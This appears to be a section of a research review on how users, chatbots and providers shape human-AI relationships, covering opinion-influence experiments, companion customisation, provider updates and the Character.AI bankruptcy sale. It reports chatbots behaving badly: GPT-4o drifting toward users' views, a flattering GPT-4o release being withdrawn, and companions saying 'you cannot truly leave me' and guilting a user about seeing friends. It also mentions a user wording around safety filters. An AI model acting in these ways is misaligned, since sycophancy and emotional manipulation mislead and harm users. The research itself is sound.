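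*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 31 user simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback than 451 people did, and that more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also describes a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks. Simulated users can help researchers find out what a chatbot might do under pressure, but researchers shouldn't use them to estimate how a chatbot changes people without first checking the simulated reactions against real ones.

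### Measuring change on both sides

An experiment on opinions shows how to measure influence in both directions between real people and a chatbot. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (*Beyond One-Way Influence*, 2025) recruited 266 Americans and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The others debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side and, for half of these participants, was also given personal information about them. The researchers measured both parties' positions before and after, and expressed them on a five-point scale.

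| Group | Average change in people | Average change in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 (by design) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the chatbot did not change their views significantly more than people who read a statement. GPT-4o moved much further than they did, usually towards the person's view. Of the 84 debates with the standard chatbot, there were 44 in which the gap between their views narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and 22 in which it narrowed mainly because the person moved. People noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

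The comparison favours the user, though, because GPT-4o's starting opinion was an assigned role, and models may gradually drop a role even if nobody argues with them. The fixed statement couldn't change, so it doesn't show how far the chatbot would have drifted anyway. People did have a comparison group, and they needed one because the study counted movement in either direction as change, so some of the 0.75 probably comes from people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

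Jiang and colleagues also looked at single turns, comparing each party's consecutive messages to see whether its position had changed after the other's reply. Changes became rarer as the debates went on, and this decline was faster for people than for GPT-4o. People had been fairly flexible early in the debate, which a before-and-after survey alone would have missed because most ended up close to where they had started.

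The same approach could work for the relational frame, with a scale from tool (0) to friend (100) in place of opinions. People could rate the relationship themselves. A chatbot has no comparable view to report, so coders could rate its replies to a neutral test message, sent to a copy of the conversation as in Chen's experiment. Influence would then be:

User's influence = change in the chatbot − change in the same chatbot after neutral messages

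Chatbot's influence = change in the user − change in similar users who talk to a neutral chatbot

Suppose a user starts at 20 and a chatbot with a friendly system prompt starts at 80. By the end, the user is at 30 and the chatbot is at 40. If the chatbot would have fallen only to 75 with neutral messages, the user accounts for 35 points of its 40-point drop. If similar users move from 20 to 28 with a neutral chatbot, the friendly chatbot accounts for only 2 points of this user's 10-point rise.

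## Control from outside the transcript: settings, product changes and users' own accounts

Both formulas count only influence that passes through messages. A user can also change the relationship in a settings menu, and a company can change it with a software update, but neither change produces a turn that researchers can code.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, describe a woman who modelled a chatbot on a man who had rejected her. She wrote in its prompt that he didn't like her. When she later asked to be his girlfriend, the chatbot said no, and she felt as if the real man had rejected her again. The transcript alone would show the chatbot refusing her, but not that she had more or less written the refusal into its prompt beforehand.

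### What a log leaves out

Users and providers can each set the frame before a conversation or between its turns. The table shows how this could change the reading of Sam's transcript.

| Hidden move | Who makes it | Example from Sam's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | user | If Sam had written "Ask how I feel before you help", the question in A3 would be uptake of Sam's bid. |
| Saved memory (notes carried over from earlier chats) | user or chatbot | If the notes covered months of practice at saying no, "Look how far we've come" would refer to something real. |
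| Regenerated reply | user | If Sam had discarded a finished email and asked for another reply, the delay would be partly Sam's choice. |
| Edited message | user | If U3 had first read "Don't call me Sam", the log would no longer contain the objection. |
| System prompt | provider or developer | If it said "Explore feelings before doing tasks", A2 and A3 would carry out a company's bid. |
| Training or update | provider | If the same request had produced an email a week earlier, an update might explain the change. |

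Each hidden move explains only part of a conversation. An instruction to ask about feelings doesn't account for "love", for example.

Regenerated replies can also distort counts. Suppose a chatbot uses a pet name in 10% of its replies, and a user who likes pet names regenerates any reply without one, up to four times. The chance of getting a pet name within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the log keeps only the last version, the chatbot will seem to use pet names about four times as often as it does.

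The lock-in tests showed that a chatbot can keep a stance after someone removes the prompt that produced it, so analysts need to know when each instruction applied as well as its wording.

### How people steer their companions

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied how people use these controls in relationships with general-purpose chatbots. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and interviewed 13 people. They also ran a survey, but kept only 43 of its 502 responses after removing spam and low-quality answers. Of those 43, 93% had used ChatGPT for the relationship, and only 23% had started using AI with a relationship in mind.

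People most often steered a companion by writing instructions and by asking it in conversation to behave differently. They were more reluctant to edit its memory or delete chats. After an update, many interviewees repeated "anchor words", phrases from earlier conversations that they hoped would bring back the old personality. Some moved a companion to another company's chatbot by copying over its instructions and memory logs.

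One woman wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering safety filters, so a search of her log for affectionate words would miss one of the most important ones.

The companions also seemed to help steer the relationship. Some interviewees said that their companion had suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", and treated this as the start of the relationship. Others let the companion organise its own memory documents or write its own instructions, which makes it harder to decide whose bid a setting is. If a chatbot drafts the line "Call her my wife" and the user saves it, the chatbot made the bid and the user took it up, although only the user could change the settings.

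Many people chose to give their companions little direction. Some wanted to discover a personality rather than design one, and the survey respondents as a group leaned towards letting their companions develop on their own.

The survey also asked how much each party "controls/influences" the relationship. Respondents rated themselves highest, then the companion, then the company. The difference between their ratings of themselves and the company was statistically significant, but the difference between their ratings of the companion and the company was not. Lee and colleagues used a test designed for two separate groups, although the same people gave all the ratings. Comparing each person's own ratings might have given a clearer answer.

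Interviewees felt the company's influence most when it changed the model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 with little warning, and people described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored". A few preferred the new model, including one who found it less sycophantic. Reddit posts had been growing more positive and confident before the release, and gradually became more negative and less confident after it. Some of that shift may come from sampling. The researchers combined the community's highest-rated posts with its newest ones, so the later data probably contains more posts that few people had liked.

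### Directors, and users who stopped directing

Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people, mostly young women, who were in romantic or intimate relationships with chatbots. They recruited the participants through the Chinese social media platform rednote. The relationships had lasted between 1 and 58 months, and the recordings total more than 62 hours.

One participant compared her early role-play chats to making a film. When the chatbot didn't follow her storyline, she changed its reply or asked for a new one. "I am the director on set, exerting absolute control," she said. Because she had removed the replies that didn't follow the story, her log would show a character who always understood it.

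Six others came to dislike this kind of control and deleted all their instructions. One said that "even giving him a prompt felt like bullying him". The six wanted the chatbot to act as an independent partner.

Emptying the user's instructions doesn't leave a chatbot free to choose, because the provider's system prompt, the model's training and any saved history remain. The companies therefore gained some of the control that these users gave up. One of the six, despite emptying her instructions, said that she kept strict control because her companion couldn't yet manage without it, and she lectured it about the weight of its promises.

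Some participants felt that emotional dependence had reversed the balance. One recalled her chatbot telling her that it had always held the autonomy, "because you cannot truly leave me". That statement is a bid, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot had the autonomy it claimed. Another participant said that whenever he mentioned going out with close female friends, his companion went quiet and said she hoped he wouldn't forget her, and he felt as though he was betraying her. His guilt isn't yet uptake, but cancelling plans or asking her permission would be.

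Pang and colleagues conclude that the user leads these relationships and that the chatbot amplifies whatever emotional state the user brings. Their interviews can't establish this, because the researchers didn't measure how participants felt before the relationships began. A chatbot that made a cheerful person anxious could look like an amplifier if that person later remembered always being anxious. The researchers also recruited only people whose relationships were continuing, so anyone who had left because a companion wouldn't follow directions is missing from the sample.

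### The provider's power to revise a relationship

The philosopher Benjamin Lange thinks that debates about users and chatbots overlook the company. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People in personal relationships expect commitment, confide in each other and make up after a betrayal. These expectations presuppose that each party's contributions are its own, that no outsider can decide how either party behaves, and that no outsider can replace either party while the relationship continues.
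2. A provider decides how a companion chatbot responds, can alter this at any time, and can replace the model while the name and chat history stay the same. All three conditions therefore fail.
3. The provider can thus revise the relationship unilaterally, and the user can't hold it to account within the conversation. Complaining to the chatbot doesn't reach whoever made the change.
4. Anyone who deliberately leads others to rely on something takes on obligations towards them.
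5. It is a further wrong to create a situation that gives people good reason to expect something the situation can't provide.
6. Companies design companion products to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship, for example through memory, names and warmth.
7. There is therefore a serious moral reason against designing such products, although other considerations could outweigh it.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that parents hire a nanny, set her duties and can dismiss her, yet she can still have a real relationship with their child. Lange answers that parents control the nanny's role but not her character. They can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else, and the child will notice. A provider, by contrast, can change a companion's temperament overnight and leave everything else the same.

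The hardest objection to answer is that users know they are talking to a company's product. Someone who knows the company can update it has little reason to expect a friend's constancy. Lange replies that the design produces the expectation whatever the user believes, and that companies intend it to. This explains why people feel betrayed, but the fifth premise requires the expectation to be reasonable as well as felt. A viewer may grieve when a television series kills off a character, but that grief doesn't give the viewer a claim against the writers. Lange argues that companions differ from fiction because a companion builds the expectation through a long two-way exchange.

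That distinction is convincing when the product promises continuity. A user has some reason to expect continuity from a companion that writes "I'll always be here for you", but much less from one whose provider announces each change a month ahead. Lange's proposals include advance notice, an opt-out period, and a way for users to take their chat history elsewhere. The people in Lee and colleagues' study who kept backups evidently expected changes, but some still felt loss when the changes came.

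Frame control depends only on the argument's second and third premises, which are descriptive. A provider that never updates its chatbot has the power to revise the relationship but doesn't use it. That power also has limits, because users can influence a company, though they usually have to do it outside the conversation. Pang and colleagues recount that Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it for existing users after a backlash. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

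Lange makes an exception for companions that run on the user's own computer, because no outsider can revise them. One woman in Pang and colleagues' study had built such a companion with her girlfriend. After the couple broke up, she asked the chatbot to be her girlfriend instead, and it refused. It later stopped working, and it still refused after she got it running again. She accepted the alternative it offered and now describes herself and the chatbot as more like family. Her request failed even though no provider could change the chatbot.

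### Character.AI changes hands

The company behind Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, is selling this power over its characters. Its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts and that a court hearing will be held in December. The company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

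The buyer was incorporated only on 13 November, and Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it only after the judge insisted (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Its earlier bid of $10 million depended on moving users' chats without asking for their consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

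If the court approves the sale, an adult user could open the app in January and find the same character and chat history, but a different company would decide how the character talks. The new owner may change nothing. But if the character became colder or more romantic, someone reading only the transcript would attribute the change to the character or to the user's previous message. A researcher comparing chats from November and January should record the date of the sale and any updates around it.

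### What users say the relationship is

One way to find out about the relationship is to ask users. Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg (2023), in *Servant by default?*, surveyed 729 frequent users of conversational AI in two studies, using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships combine four modes:

| Mode | What it is based on | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority ranking | rank and command | commander and soldier |
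| Market pricing | costs and benefits | members of a working group |
| Communal sharing | what people have in common | family |
| Equality matching | taking turns and keeping a balance | flatmates |

Participants rated how well statements such as "Decisions are made together" described the relationship. Their answers didn't separate the last two modes, so the researchers combined them as "peer bonding". Participants saw the relationship more as master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as peer bonding. This didn't depend on their age, gender or other demographics, or on whether the researchers called the device a "voice assistant" or "conversational AI".

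The survey covered voice assistants, and the first group answered it in June 2021. Most of them had Amazon's Alexa in mind, which mainly responds to commands, so the result is a poor guide to how people see today's chatbots. The finding that the modes aren't exclusive is more lasting. Someone can give a chatbot orders and also feel close to it, so a question that forces people to choose between "tool" and "friend" will miss some relationships.

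People may also describe one relationship with a chatbot and act out another. Gulay and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 45 minutes to use a chatbot to analyse invented interviews. The researchers compared the chat logs with what participants said in surveys and discussions, and called any mismatch "relational dissonance". One participant said that AI was a car they were driving, but had written "Excellent work!" to Claude. The researchers classed seven participants as directors, who gave the chatbot orders, and seven as trainers, who corrected and guided it. Some participants moved from giving orders to collaborating to deferring within minutes.

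The evidence for a mismatch is weaker in some cases than in others. Praise can be a habit, or a practical way to show a chatbot which answers to repeat. Another participant compared AI to a powerful calculator and wrote firm instructions. The instructions seem consistent with the comparison, but Gulay and colleagues counted them as dissonance, reasoning that a predictable tool wouldn't need such careful control. If both praise and firm instructions count against the "tool" view, it's hard to see what a participant could have written to support it.

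The instructions also told participants to work "in partnership with your AI", which may have encouraged some of the friendliness. Gulay and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch might be less common when people aren't being observed.

### When the user's account and the transcript disagree

The relational frame depends on how the speakers act, so the transcript is the best evidence of it. But users know things the transcript doesn't contain, such as what they wrote in the settings, which replies they discarded, and whether they were playing along. Averaging the two sources would obscure what each one shows. Researchers should code the transcript before they read the user's account, then add the settings, and finally ask the user about particular turns.

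Suppose 20 bids changed the frame over a month. Coders credit 15 to the chatbot and 5 to the user, who insists they were in charge. But the user had requested 9 of the chatbot's 15 in custom instructions. Crediting those to the user gives 14 for the user and 6 for the chatbot, so the user was largely right. If the user had requested none of them, the original count would stand. In that case, researchers should report the user's answer separately as perceived control, which the interviews about the chatbot Day also measured.

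The chatbot's remaining 6 bids might still come from a system prompt or an update. If the older version is still available, researchers can give the same conversation to both versions and compare their replies. Otherwise they should record the source as unknown, since attributing the bids to the chatbot would hide the provider's influence.

A user may also describe a romance when the log contains only spreadsheet work. Before deciding that the user is exaggerating, researchers should check whether they have the right log. Some of Pang and colleagues' participants kept the relationship in a separate thread from their work chats.

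Some users call the chatbot a tool but write to it warmly. Coders should still apply the earlier test of what later turns presuppose. "You get me" passed that test, but "Excellent work!" would not pass. If Sam later said, "It's just something I use for emails", coders should keep their reading of U4 and record Sam's view beside it.

Sam might also say, "I was humouring it so that it would write the email." In that case, "You get me" would be uptake without a lasting change of frame. Sam's next chat could help test this explanation, because someone who was only humouring the chatbot would have little reason to begin by telling it about their evening.
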